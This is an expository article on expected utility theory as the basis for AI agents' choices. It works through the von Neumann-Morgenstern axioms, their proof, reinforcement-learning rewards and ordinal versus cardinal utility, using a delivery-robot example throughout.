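# Expected utility theory as the foundation for how AI agents choose among actions

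## Outcomes, lotteries, preferences and rewards: the basic concepts

Expected utility theory describes how to choose when the results of one's actions are uncertain. An agent, which may be a person or a machine, gives each possible result a number (its utility) and a probability, then takes the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which is the choice of suitable means to whatever ends one has. Designers of AI systems adopted the theory as a definition of what a rational agent does. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards, uses a closely related rule.

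### A robot with two routes

A delivery robot has to carry a parcel across town by one of two routes. The parcel may arrive on time, late or damaged. On the fast route, which crosses cobbles and heavy traffic, it arrives on time with probability 0.8, late with probability 0.1 and damaged with probability 0.1. On the slow route, which follows quiet streets, it is never damaged, but it arrives on time with probability 0.3 and late with probability 0.7.

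"On time", "late" and "damaged" are the outcomes. An outcome is a description of what may result from a choice, complete in every respect that matters to the agent's preferences. Johanna Thoma's *Decision Theory* reports a test for completeness from the decision theorist James Joyce. If adding some circumstance to an outcome would make the agent like it more or less, the description is still too coarse. So if the robot's owner minds a delay of two hours more than one of ten minutes, "late" has to be split into several outcomes. In practice nobody describes outcomes this fully, because the table of outcomes for any real decision would be enormous. Joyce allows an agent to work with a simplified problem as long as it has good reason to think the full one would have the same solution. The robot's three outcomes are a simplification of this kind.

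A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, whether or not any gambling is involved. Each route is a lottery, and so is an outcome that is certain to happen, since it has probability 1.

An agent's preference relation is the set of its judgements of the form "A is at least as good as B", where A and B are lotteries. The agent strictly prefers A to B if it judges A at least as good as B but does not judge B at least as good as A. It is indifferent if it judges each at least as good as the other. Thoma distinguishes two readings of preference. Preferring A to B can mean finding A more worth choosing, or being disposed to choose A when both are on offer. The second is easier to check in a machine, since an experimenter can offer it both options and observe which it chooses.

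A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes in a way that represents a preference relation. Suppose the robot's utilities are 100 for a parcel on time, 60 for a late one and 0 for a damaged one. The expected utility of a route is the average of these utilities, weighted by the probability of each outcome on that route.

| Outcome | Utility | Probability, fast route | Probability, slow route |
|---|---|---|---|
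| On time | 100 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Late | 60 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Damaged | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Expected utility** | | **86** | **72** |

The sum is 0.8 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 + 0.1 × 0 = 86 for the fast route and 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72 for the slow route, so the robot should take the fast one. If the parcel holds a book that nobody is waiting for, the owner might put the utility of a late arrival at 90. The sums are then 89 for the fast route and 93 for the slow one, so the robot should take the slow route, even though the three outcomes are still ranked in the same order.

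The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that contemporary decision theorists mostly treat utility as a measure of preference, which need not follow pleasure or profit. A person may prefer giving money to charity over spending it on dinners, for example. The robot's numbers represent what its owner or designer wants from it, whether or not the robot has feelings.

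### From expected money to expected utility

The oldest version of the rule was to multiply each possible gain in money by its probability and add the results. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli objected to this in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738). He imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal chances. By the old rule the ticket is worth 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. He proposed averaging the utility of the money to the person concerned instead of the money itself. His working hypothesis was that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has, which makes utility grow as the logarithm of wealth. In one of his examples, a Petersburg merchant expects a cargo worth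 10,000 rubles, five ships in a hundred sink on the way, and insurance costs 800 rubles. The average loss is only 500 rubles, so by the old rule no merchant should insure at that price. By Bernoulli's rule, the merchant should insure if the rest of his fortune is below about 5,043 rubles.

Bernoulli had to assume both the shape of the curve and the averaging, and he admitted exceptions to the curve, such as a rich prisoner who needs 2,000 ducats more to buy his freedom. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern instead derived a utility function from assumptions about preferences. EconPort's *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory* describes this as a move from a utility function over wealth to one over lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as known and proved that if an agent's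 preferences among lotteries satisfy a few axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. This kind of result is called a representation theorem. The averaging that Bernoulli assumed follows from the axioms, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them.

*What is AI?* (2024), a set of notes that follows the introduction to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, recounts that in the early decades of AI, researchers built agents on logic, and these agents made definite plans to reach specific goals. Later methods used probability and machine learning and aimed at the best expected outcome. The delivery robot shows why a goal alone is not enough. Neither route guarantees an intact parcel on time, and the goal "deliver on time and intact" gives no way to weigh a likely delay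 against a one-in-ten chance of breakage. Utilities make that comparison possible. The notes add that this standard of rationality also appeals to engineers because it is mathematically precise, so a designer can often work backwards from it to an agent that provably meets it.

In *Rational Decisions*, from their AI course at Berkeley, Russell and Song state that a rational agent should choose the action that maximises its expected utility, given its knowledge. They then ask where utilities come from, how we know that averaging makes sense, and what happens if no utilities describe our preferences. In *Preferences and Utility*, the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* starts from preferences instead and leaves the reader to decide whether each axiom is reasonable.

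### Rewards over time

So far the robot has made one decision, but a working robot decides again at every junction, and each choice affects what it can do at the next. Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary for these sequences of decisions.

The state is the situation at a given moment, here the robot's position, the time and the condition of the parcel. A history is the sequence of the agent's observations and actions so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. Part of the robot's policy might be "at the bridge, turn left if the parcel is fragile". The reward is the number the agent receives at each step.

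A Markov decision process (MDP) combines these concepts. *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective* (Yang and Wang, 2020) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. The current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, so earlier events matter only through their effect on the current state. The reward also depends only on the latest step. If neither the probabilities nor the reward function change over time, some policy that uses only the current state is at least as good as any other. A robot that sees only part of its situation may do better by also using its history.

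The discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 by which value one step later is multiplied. The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually discounted in this way: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the reward at the first step. The standard objective in reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Beside the expected utility formula it looks like this:

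Expected utility of action a = the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o | a) × u(o)

Expected return of policy π = the sum, over all histories h, of P(h | π) × (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given the action, and P(h | π) is the probability of the history given the policy. When there are too many histories to list, an integral replaces the sum. Both lines are weighted averages. The policy corresponds to the action, the complete history to the outcome, and the return to the utility.

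But u(o) can be any number, whereas the return has to be a sum of step-by-step rewards with weights that shrink at a fixed rate. Suppose the robot's designer gives a reward of 100 when an intact parcel arrives and 0 at every other step, and that a parcel on time arrives at step 2 and a late one at step 4, counting from 0. With γ = 0.9, the return is 81 for a parcel on time and about 66 for a late one. The fast route has an expected return of 71.4 and the slow one 70.2, so the best policy takes the fast route. With γ = 0.95, the expected returns are 80.3 and 84.1, so the best policy takes the slow route. The designer never specified how bad it is to be late, so the discount factor determined it, and a designer who picked 0.9 out of habit would have decided how much lateness matters without realizing it.

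Utilities and rewards also differ in origin. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction, a utility function summarises existing preferences. A reward function usually comes first, from a designer who hopes it will order policies correctly. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words of a language, because a reward of 7 has no meaning on its own and acquires one only through the preferences over policies that the rewards together determine. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem yields a utility for each outcome, but it does not imply that the utility of a whole history splits into a discounted sum of rewards. That takes a further assumption about time, and the reward hypothesis, the thesis that maximising accumulated reward can capture any goal, depends on that assumption. Yang and Wang therefore move too quickly when they justify maximising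 expected reward by appeal to the theorem and treat "utility" and "reward" as interchangeable there.

### Three claims and three uses

"The robot maximises expected utility" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

Saying that a robot maximizes expected utility can mean only that a utility function represents the pattern of its choices. A robot's entire decision procedure might be a line of code that sends fragile parcels by the slow route and all others by the fast one. It never calculates an expected utility, but an observer can assign utilities, with a large loss for broken china and a small one for a dented book, under which each of its choices has the highest expected utility. Thoma notes that representation theorems establish only that choices can be represented this way, and that the same choices may allow other representations.

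A stronger claim is that the robot computes expected utilities, meaning that it represents probabilities and utilities, combines them, and compares the results before it moves. Checking this requires looking at the program or at the workings of the trained network. A robot that computes expected utilities may still make choices that no single utility function fits, for instance if the errors in its probability estimates change from one calculation to the next. Thoma points out that an agent that calculates expected utilities poorly may do better by following a simple rule of thumb.

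A further claim is that training by reward gives an agent reward as its goal. During training, an algorithm uses the reward to adjust the policy; in Yang and Wang's description, actions that lead to satisfactory outcomes become a stronger part of the learner's behaviour. This explains how the behaviour arose, but not what the trained robot pursues, if it pursues anything. A robot rewarded for intact deliveries might now pursue intact deliveries, or the beep of the recipient's scanner that triggered the reward, or it might just have a habit of turning left at the bakery. On the streets where it trained, its behaviour would look the same in each case. Experiments on animals suggest a way to distinguish them. Abel and Ho describe a test in which the experimenter moves the water in a maze. If a rat soon stops running to the old place, psychologists take this as evidence of a goal; otherwise they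 attribute the behaviour to habit. Abel and Ho also write that the reward function in an MDP represents the agent's goal, but this is a convention for stating the task and doesn't establish what a trained system pursues.

Expected utility theory can be used normatively, as a standard for how an agent ought to choose, or descriptively, to explain or predict how people, animals or machines do choose. Its descriptive record is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory makes faulty predictions in many real-life situations, but that this does not settle whether people should follow it. Inferring an agent's beliefs and desires from its choices requires more than a good fit between the theory and those choices. According to Thoma, the choices have to reflect the agent's preferences, the preferences have to obey the axioms most of the time, and the probabilities and utilities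 from the theorem have to match what the agent actually believes and wants.

Engineers use expected utility theory by writing down a utility or reward function and then building or training a system to score highly on it. They can do this without believing that people choose in this way, or even that they should. The problems they face are more practical: the computation may be too slow, or the function may leave out something the designer cares about. For example, if the function rewards a delivery robot for arriving on time but doesn't penalise damage, a robot that maximises it perfectly may still break the china it is carrying.

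## The four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and the theorem they prove

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives expected utility from four axioms about preferences among lotteries: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four.

In standard notation, A ≽ B means the agent judges A at least as good as B, A ≻ B means it strictly prefers A to B, and A ~ B means it is indifferent between them.

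### Mixtures of lotteries

The continuity and independence axioms are about mixtures of lotteries. If A and B are lotteries and p is a number from 0 to 1, the mixture pA + (1 − p)B gives each outcome p times its probability under A plus (1 − p) times its probability under B. The delivery robot could produce a mixture by tossing a coin, then taking the fast route on heads and the slow route on tails. Its parcel would then arrive on time with probability 0.55, late with probability 0.40 and damaged with probability 0.05.

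This definition assumes that the agent cares only about the probabilities of the final outcomes, not the steps that produce them. A coin toss followed by a drive is a compound lottery, a gamble whose prizes are further gambles. If a third route offered the same three probabilities without a coin toss, it would be the same lottery, because a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, and the agent could not prefer one to the other. Some textbooks list this as a separate axiom, the reduction of compound lotteries. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025), a version of the theorem written for a computer proof checker, calculates mixtures outcome by outcome, as above, so the reduction follows from the definition.

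An owner who hates not knowing which way the robot went prefers the third route to the coin toss. The theory can describe this owner only if the outcomes include the suspense, for example by splitting "on time" into "on time after an anxious wait" and "on time without one". Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged this restriction, writing that nobody could formulate a specific utility of gambling at this level without contradiction.

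### Completeness and transitivity

**Completeness:** for any lotteries A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both).

A robot that ranks routes by their chance of arriving on time satisfies completeness, because for any two chances, one is at least as large as the other. The robot can violate completeness if it instead ranks one route at least as good as another only when it is at least as likely to arrive on time and no more likely to cause damage. If a fast route is more likely to arrive on time but a slow route is less likely to cause damage, the robot ranks neither at least as good as the other.

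Having no judgement is different from being indifferent. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), a paper on which goals rewards can express, explains that someone equally satisfied with an apple and a banana has made a judgement about them, while someone who finds justice and mercy incomparable has not. The difference is hard to see in behaviour, because the cautious robot has to take one of the routes out of the depot whether it is indifferent between them or has no judgement about them.

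**Transitivity:** if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

The robot that goes by punctuality satisfies this too. A robot that decides by majority vote among several criteria may not. Suppose it can go by the bridge, through the park or along the ring road, and ranks them as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | Bridge | Park | Ring road |
| Safety of the parcel | Park | Ring road | Bridge |
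| Battery use | Ring road | Bridge | Park |

The bridge beats the park on travel time and battery use. The park beats the ring road on travel time and safety. The ring road beats the bridge on safety and battery use, so the robot's preferences run in a circle. No utilities can represent these preferences, because the bridge's utility would have to be higher than the park's, the park's higher than the ring road's, and the ring road's higher than the bridge's. A designer could easily build this robot by accident, because each criterion gives a consistent ranking by itself.

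### Continuity

**Continuity** means that if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p from 0 to 1 such that pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.

Let A be a parcel that arrives on time, B one that arrives late and C one that arrives damaged, each for certain. Suppose the owner can choose between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. She prefers the gamble at p = 1 and the late parcel at p = 0. Continuity requires that she be indifferent at some p in between. In the rest of this section, the owner is indifferent at p = 0.8.

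A robot with an absolute priority violates the continuity axiom. Suppose it always prefers the lottery with the smaller chance of damage and considers punctuality only to break ties. It prefers a parcel that is certain to be on time to one that is certain to be late, but if the on-time parcel has even a one-in-a-billion chance of damage, it prefers the late one. If p is the probability that the parcel arrives on time and undamaged rather than damaged, the robot prefers this gamble to the late parcel at p = 1 and prefers the late parcel at every p below 1, so no value of p makes it indifferent. The robot satisfies the other three axioms, but it would deliver every parcel late to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of breaking one.

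### Independence

**Independence** requires that, for any lotteries A, B and C and any p with 0 < p < 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

Suppose that on one day in five a parade closes both routes and the parcel arrives late. The robot must choose between the plans "fast route unless there is a parade" and "slow route unless there is a parade". A parade is equally likely and has the same result under both plans, so the plans differ only on the other days. A robot that prefers the fast route on those days should therefore prefer the first plan. Bowling and colleagues give the same argument with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. The first coin gives an apple on heads, the second gives a banana, and both give chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, whatever the chance of heads.

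The argument for independence is persuasive, but Bowling and colleagues note that people once found the axiom unlikely and were therefore sceptical of von Neumann and Morgenstern's results. A plausible rule for choosing actions can violate independence. In the earlier example, with utilities of 100, 60 and 0 for "on time", "late" and "damaged", the fast route scored 86 and the slow one 72. Suppose the designer also deducts 2 points for each percentage point of risk of damage, up to a maximum of 20. The fast route has a 10 per cent risk, so it loses 20 points and drops to 66, and the robot now prefers the slow route at 72.

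Suppose that the parcel has a 50 per cent chance of being already broken when the robot collects it. This mixes each route equally with "damaged", and the average falls to 43 for the fast route and 36 for the slow one. Both routes now carry the full deduction of 20, which leaves 23 and 16, so the robot prefers the fast route. It has reversed its preference because of a possibility that is the same for both routes. The designer's reasoning has some sense to it, since a bit more risk may seem unimportant if the parcel is quite likely broken anyway, and the robot's other preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. People make a similar reversal in the Allais paradox, the best-known evidence against independence as a description of human choice.

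Without the "if and only if", the axiom would run only from a preference between A and B to a preference between their mixtures, and an agent could satisfy all four axioms yet have preferences that no utilities fit. Consider a robot that knows only the outcomes "on time" and "damaged" and cares only whether arriving on time is possible. It is indifferent between all lotteries with some chance of "on time", however small, and ranks certain damage below them all. Its preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and mixing never reverses them, though it may turn a strict preference into indifference. But indifference between "on time" for certain and a 50 per cent chance of it would require the two outcomes to have equal utility, and the robot strictly prefers "on time" to "damaged".

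The reverse direction of the axiom excludes this robot. Mixing "on time" half and half with itself gives a certainty of being on time, while mixing "damaged" half and half with "on time" gives a 50 per cent chance. The robot is indifferent between these two mixtures, so the reverse direction requires it to judge "damaged" at least as good as "on time", which it does not.

Li splits the axiom differently, into one rule that mixing preserves strict preference and another that mixing preserves indifference. Given completeness, the two rules together are equivalent to the two-way version. Suppose the mixture with A is at least as good as the mixture with B, but A is not at least as good as B. Then B ≻ A by completeness, so the first rule makes the mixture with B strictly better, which contradicts the assumption.

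### The theorem and its proof

For a finite set of outcomes, the theorem is as follows. A preference relation over lotteries satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all lotteries A and B,

A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B),

where EU(A) is the expected utility of A under u. The function u is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that any other function that does the job has the form a × u + b, with a greater than 0.

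It is easy to show that ranking options by expected utility satisfies the four axioms. Completeness and transitivity hold because, of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive. The expected utility of a mixture is p × EU(A) + (1 − p) × EU(C), which passes through every value between EU(C) and EU(A) as p goes from 0 to 1, so continuity holds. Independence holds because subtracting (1 − p) × EU(C) from both sides of the comparison between mixtures and dividing by p leaves the comparison between A and B.

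The harder part is to get from the axioms to utilities. The proof for finitely many outcomes is also a recipe for finding them.

The proof relies on one preliminary result, that a larger chance of a better outcome is better. Suppose the robot strictly prefers "on time" to "damaged". Let G be a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of "on time" and a 20 per cent chance of "damaged", and compare it with a gamble where those chances are 60 and 40 per cent. Independence implies G ≻ "damaged", because replacing "on time" with "damaged" in G leaves only "damaged". The 60 per cent gamble is the mixture ¾G + ¼"damaged", since three quarters of 80 is 60, and G itself is ¾G + ¼G. These mixtures differ only in the last quarter, so independence implies that G is better. The same argument works for any pair of probabilities.

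Because the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, a finite list of outcomes has a best and a worst member, here "on time" and "damaged". If the agent is indifferent between those two, it is indifferent between all lotteries, and giving every outcome the same utility represents its preferences. Otherwise, we set u(on time) = 1 and u(damaged) = 0.

Continuity then gives each remaining outcome a probability of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, at which the agent is indifferent between the gamble and the outcome itself. There is only one such probability, because a larger chance of the best outcome would make the gamble strictly better. This probability is the utility. The owner is indifferent between a late parcel and an 80 per cent chance of one on time, so u(late) = 0.8. (In the earlier example, with 60 out of 100, she would have been indifferent at 60 per cent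 and so minded lateness more.)

Next, independence allows the owner to replace "late" on each route with the gamble she considers equally good, while the route's other possible outcomes stay as they are. On the fast route, the 10 per cent chance of "late" becomes an 8 per cent chance of "on time" and a 2 per cent chance of "damaged". On the slow route, the 70 per cent chance of "late" becomes 56 per cent "on time" and 14 per cent "damaged". The reduction of compound lotteries then allows her to add these chances to those already on each route.

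| | On time | Late | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Fast route after substitution | 0.88 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Slow route | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Slow route after substitution | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 |

With more outcomes, the owner would repeat the substitution until only the best and worst were left. Each route is now equivalent to a gamble between the same two outcomes. By the preliminary result, she prefers an 88 per cent chance of "on time" to an 86 per cent chance, so by transitivity she prefers the fast route.

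The fast route's expected utility is also 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.88. The two figures match for any lottery, because substitution multiplies each outcome's probability by its utility and adds the results. Bernoulli assumed this averaging, but here it follows from the arithmetic of compound lotteries. On this scale, a lottery's expected utility is the probability of the best outcome in the two-outcome gamble that the agent considers equally good.

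### Why the utilities are unique up to scale and starting point

The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary choices. Suppose another function v also represents the owner's preferences. She is indifferent between "late" and an 80 per cent chance of "on time", so both must have the same expected utility under v:

v(late) = 0.8 × v(on time) + 0.2 × v(damaged)

If v(on time) is 50 and v(damaged) is −10, then v(late) has to be 38. In general, for every outcome o,

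v(o) = u(o) × v(best) + (1 − u(o)) × v(worst) = [v(best) − v(worst)] × u(o) + v(worst)

This has the form a × u(o) + b, and a is positive because the agent strictly prefers the best outcome to the worst. Any two functions that represent the same preferences are therefore positive affine transformations of each other. If the agent is indifferent among all outcomes, both functions are constant and differ only by an added number. Conversely, replacing u with a × u + b, where a is positive, turns every expected utility EU into a × EU + b, which preserves the order of the lotteries. The zero and the unit of a utility scale are therefore conventions, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

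### What the theorem does not establish

The theorem proves that suitable numbers exist, but it doesn't prove that the agent calculates with them or wants to maximise them. The 0.8 records the owner's answer to a question about a late parcel.

For the same reason, the utility cannot have caused the answer. Saying that she is indifferent at 80 per cent because lateness has a utility of 0.8 for her only restates her indifference. Von Neumann and Morgenstern expected readers to ask whether they had proved too much, and replied that they had "practically defined numerical utility" as the quantity that one may legitimately average. An expected utility calculation causes the choice only in an agent that actually performs it.

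The theorem still has empirical content under this definition. With three outcomes, the ranking and a single number, 0.8, determine the agent's preference between any two of infinitely many lotteries, so the axioms imply predictions that can fail. Suppose the same owner prefers the slow route. Then either her preferences violate an axiom or 0.8 was not her real point of indifference. The slow route is better for anyone whose utility for "late" is above 5/6 (about 0.83), so a small mistake in her first answer could explain her choice. A failed prediction this close is therefore weak evidence against the axioms.

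The axioms also do not restrict what the agent wants. A saboteur's robot with exactly the opposite preferences, which assigns utilities of 0 to "on time", 0.2 to "late" and 1 to "damaged", satisfies all four. So does a robot that gives great weight to the safety of strangers on the pavement. The axioms require an agent's preferences among lotteries to be consistent with one another. Whether every capable agent must satisfy them is a separate question. People who argue that it must usually try to show that an agent that violates the axioms can be exploited.

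### History, generalisation and computer-checked proofs

Von Neumann and Morgenstern presented their axioms in the 1944 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* and added the proof in the 1947 second edition. Independence is hard to find in their list because they wrote indifference as an equals sign. Anyone who writes two options as equal will substitute one for the other inside a larger lottery without noticing that this requires an assumption. Later authors introduced a separate symbol for indifference and stated independence as an axiom, which made independence much easier to dispute.

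The construction above relies on there being a best and a worst outcome. If outcomes include the exact delay, there are infinitely many of them, and perhaps no worst. The mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor dealt with such cases in *An Axiomatic Approach to Measurable Utility* (1953). They replaced lotteries with a mixture space, which is any set with a mixing operation that obeys three rules:

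- Mixing A and B with all the weight on A gives A.
- The order in which one names the two ingredients makes no difference.
- Mixing a mixture of A and B with more B gives the mixture of A and B that one gets by multiplying the weights.

The last rule is a reduction of compound lotteries, stated here as an explicit condition. Herstein and Milnor assumed completeness, transitivity, a form of continuity, and independence only for 50-50 mixtures. From these they derived a utility function that gives any mixture the weighted average of its components' utilities. Lotteries over finitely many outcomes are a special case.

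More recently, researchers have checked the theorem with a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its definitions, axioms and earlier results. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, used Isabelle/HOL. The later edition of their proof document, Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, proves both directions of the theorem for any finite, non-empty set of outcomes.

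Li's 2025 version uses another proof assistant, Lean 4, and Li describes it as a complete mechanised proof with applications to AI alignment. The machine-checked parts include proofs that a larger chance of a better thing is better, that there is exactly one point of indifference, that the uniqueness clause holds and that the two forms of independence are equivalent. For the existence of a utility function, the Lean code in the paper defines u and proves that each outcome is indifferent to its two-outcome gamble. The paper gives the substitution step and the final comparison only as a prose outline.

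The applications to AI are much less well supported. Lean's "axiom" keyword makes the program accept a statement without proof. Li uses it to assume that a reward model (a learned function that scores outcomes, here fitted to comparisons between lotteries) has complete and transitive preferences if it fits a non-empty data set with no direct contradictions. Li also uses it to assume that a sample program for ranking shares satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The function that should construct utilities from preferences is a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome, so it could not have produced the sample utilities listed in a code comment, 0.85 for Apple and 0.72 for Microsoft.

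Li's continuity axiom also contains an error. It applies whenever A ≽ B ≽ C and A ≻ C, and it requires some mixture of A and C, with both weights above 0, to be strictly better than B. Let A and B both be "on time" and C be "damaged". The axiom then requires a gamble between "on time" and "damaged" that is better than "on time" for certain, but independence makes every such gamble worse. Only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy Li's axioms as printed. Requiring B to lie strictly between A and C fixes the error. Parsert and Kaliszyk's continuity axiom avoids it because it requires only that some mixture be equally as good as B, and it allows either weight to be 0.

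## Ordinal and cardinal utility: what the numbers mean

An ordinal utility function represents a ranking, so only the order of its numbers is meaningful. In a cardinal utility function, the ratios of differences between the numbers are also meaningful. An agent needs only an ordinal function to choose among outcomes that are certain, but expected utility theory relies on a cardinal one.

### Rankings and Debreu's theorem

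The robot's owner ranks "on time" above "late" and "late" above "damaged". Utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0 represent this ranking, as do 1, 0.9 and 0, and 3, 2 and 1. Any increasing transformation, such as cubing, keeps the numbers in the same order, so the new numbers represent the same ranking.

For a finite list of outcomes, completeness and transitivity guarantee that an ordinal utility function exists, because each outcome's utility can be the number of outcomes on the list that it is at least as good as. This count doesn't work with infinitely many outcomes, such as when an outcome is a pair of quantities, the delay and the battery charge left at the end. The economist Gérard Debreu's *Representation of a Preference Ordering by a Numerical Function* (1954) proves that a complete and transitive ranking has a continuous utility function, one without jumps, if the ranking itself is continuous.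 A ranking of these pairs is continuous if, whenever the owner strictly prefers one pair to another, she still does after any small enough change to either. The theorem applies to any space whose open sets can all be built from countably many of them, including every ordinary space of finitely many quantities. If an owner always puts punctuality first and looks at the battery only to break ties, her ranking is not continuous, and no utility function represents it.

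Debreu's continuity condition is about options that lie close together, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's is about mixing lotteries. Debreu's 1954 theorem gives numbers that only rank the options, and it doesn't cover averages of those numbers.

Under certainty, a ranking is enough for the agent to choose. It takes the available outcome with the highest utility, and an increasing transformation doesn't change which outcome that is. Such a transformation also preserves rates of exchange. If the owner's utility is twice the percentage of charge left minus the minutes of delay, she will accept two more minutes of delay for one more point of charge. Pairs with equal utility still have equal utility after cubing, so the rate is still two minutes a point. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) recounts how economists from Vilfredo Pareto onwards found that they could rebuild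 the theory of consumer demand on rankings alone, and then dropped the idea of measurable utility.

### Why a ranking is not enough under risk

Suppose the fast route now delivers the parcel on time with probability 0.85 and damaged with probability 0.15, while the slow route always delivers it late. If the utilities are 1 for "on time", 0.8 for "late" and 0 for "damaged", the fast route has the higher expected utility, 0.85 to 0.8. If "late" is 0.9 instead, the slow route has the higher expected utility, 0.9 to 0.85. Both sets of utilities rank the outcomes in the same order, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which route to take. The choice depends on whether the utility of "late" is above or below 0.85 when "damaged" is 0 and "on time" is 1.

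An agent can make some risky choices from the ranking alone. If one route had at least as high a chance of "on time" as the other, and at least as high a chance of "on time or late", it would be at least as good under every utility function with this order. This relation is called first-order stochastic dominance. Neither route dominates the other here, because the fast route has the better chance of being on time and the slow one has the better chance of avoiding damage.

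Developers of language models face the same problem when they train on human judgements of which response to a prompt is better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one, and model B is slightly better written on the other two. B wins two comparisons out of three, but if the correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style 0.2, A is far better. They prove that no training algorithm that uses only such comparisons can pick the best available model for every possible preference. A deployed model is in effect a lottery over prompts and responses, so choosing between models requires cardinal information. The theorem applies to comparisons between definite responses to the same prompt, and comparisons between lotteries would supply the missing cardinal information.

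### What a cardinal scale preserves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem determines the utilities up to a positive affine transformation. The table shows one such transformation of the owner's utilities next to a function that preserves only their ranking.

| | Original, u | 60u − 10 | Same ranking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| Late | 0.8 | 38 | 0.9 |
| Damaged | 0 | −10 | 0 |
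| "Late" divided by "on time" | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.9 |
| Drop from "on time" to "late", divided by drop from "late" to "damaged" | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/9 |
| Expected utility, fast route | 0.85 | 41 | 0.85 |
| Expected utility, slow route | 0.8 | 38 | 0.9 |

The affine transformation changes every utility level and the ratio of "late" to "on time". So it is meaningless to say that a late parcel is 80 per cent as good as a punctual one, or that a damaged parcel has no value because its utility is 0. The ratio of the two drops stays at a quarter, and the fast route is still the better choice. In the last column, the ratio of the drops changes and so does the choice.

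### Equal differences from lotteries alone

A ratio of differences seems to require numbers, but Bowling and colleagues show how to express one through preferences among lotteries. Suppose that A beats B by as much as C beats D. In utilities,

u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D)

Moving the subtracted terms across gives u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). Halving both sides gives

½u(A) + ½u(D) = ½u(B) + ½u(C)

Each side is now the expected utility of an even mix, so the statement about differences is equivalent to

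½A + ½D ~ ½B + ½C

To see why this works, suppose that damaged parcels are either dented, with utility 0.2, or destroyed, with utility 0. The owner is then indifferent between a coin toss for "on time" or "destroyed" and a coin toss for "late" or "dented". Switching from the second toss to the first improves "late" to "on time" on heads and worsens "dented" to "destroyed" on tails, and she is indifferent because the gain and the loss are equal.

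Other ratios require uneven mixes. A beats B by α times as much as C beats D exactly when

[1/(1 + α)]A + [α/(1 + α)]D ~ [1/(1 + α)]B + [α/(1 + α)]C

The table's ratio of a quarter means that "late" beats "damaged" by four times as much as "on time" beats "late". With α = 4, the left side is one fifth "late" and four fifths "late", which is just "late". The right side is one fifth "damaged" and four fifths "on time". The owner's 0.8 came from indifference between these two sides.

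### Utility and intensity of satisfaction

A damaged parcel is 1 lower in utility for the owner than a punctual one, and a late parcel is 0.2 lower, but these numbers do not show that damage would upset her five times as much as lateness. Earlier economists had often used "utility" to mean something like an amount of satisfaction, and in the 1950s their successors argued over whether von Neumann and Morgenstern had revived that idea. According to Quiggin's *Expected utility* (2002), the two had denied that their cardinal scale had any normative significance. Leonard Savage, who extended their theory to subjective probabilities, warned in 1954 against confusing their utility with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations". In the same year, Daniel Ellsberg's *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* distinguished the two notions. William Baumol's *The Cardinal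 Utility Which Is Ordinal* (1958) made the point more provocatively, in a passage that Econlib quotes, by saying that in the neoclassical sense the index "turns out to be just an ordinal measure".

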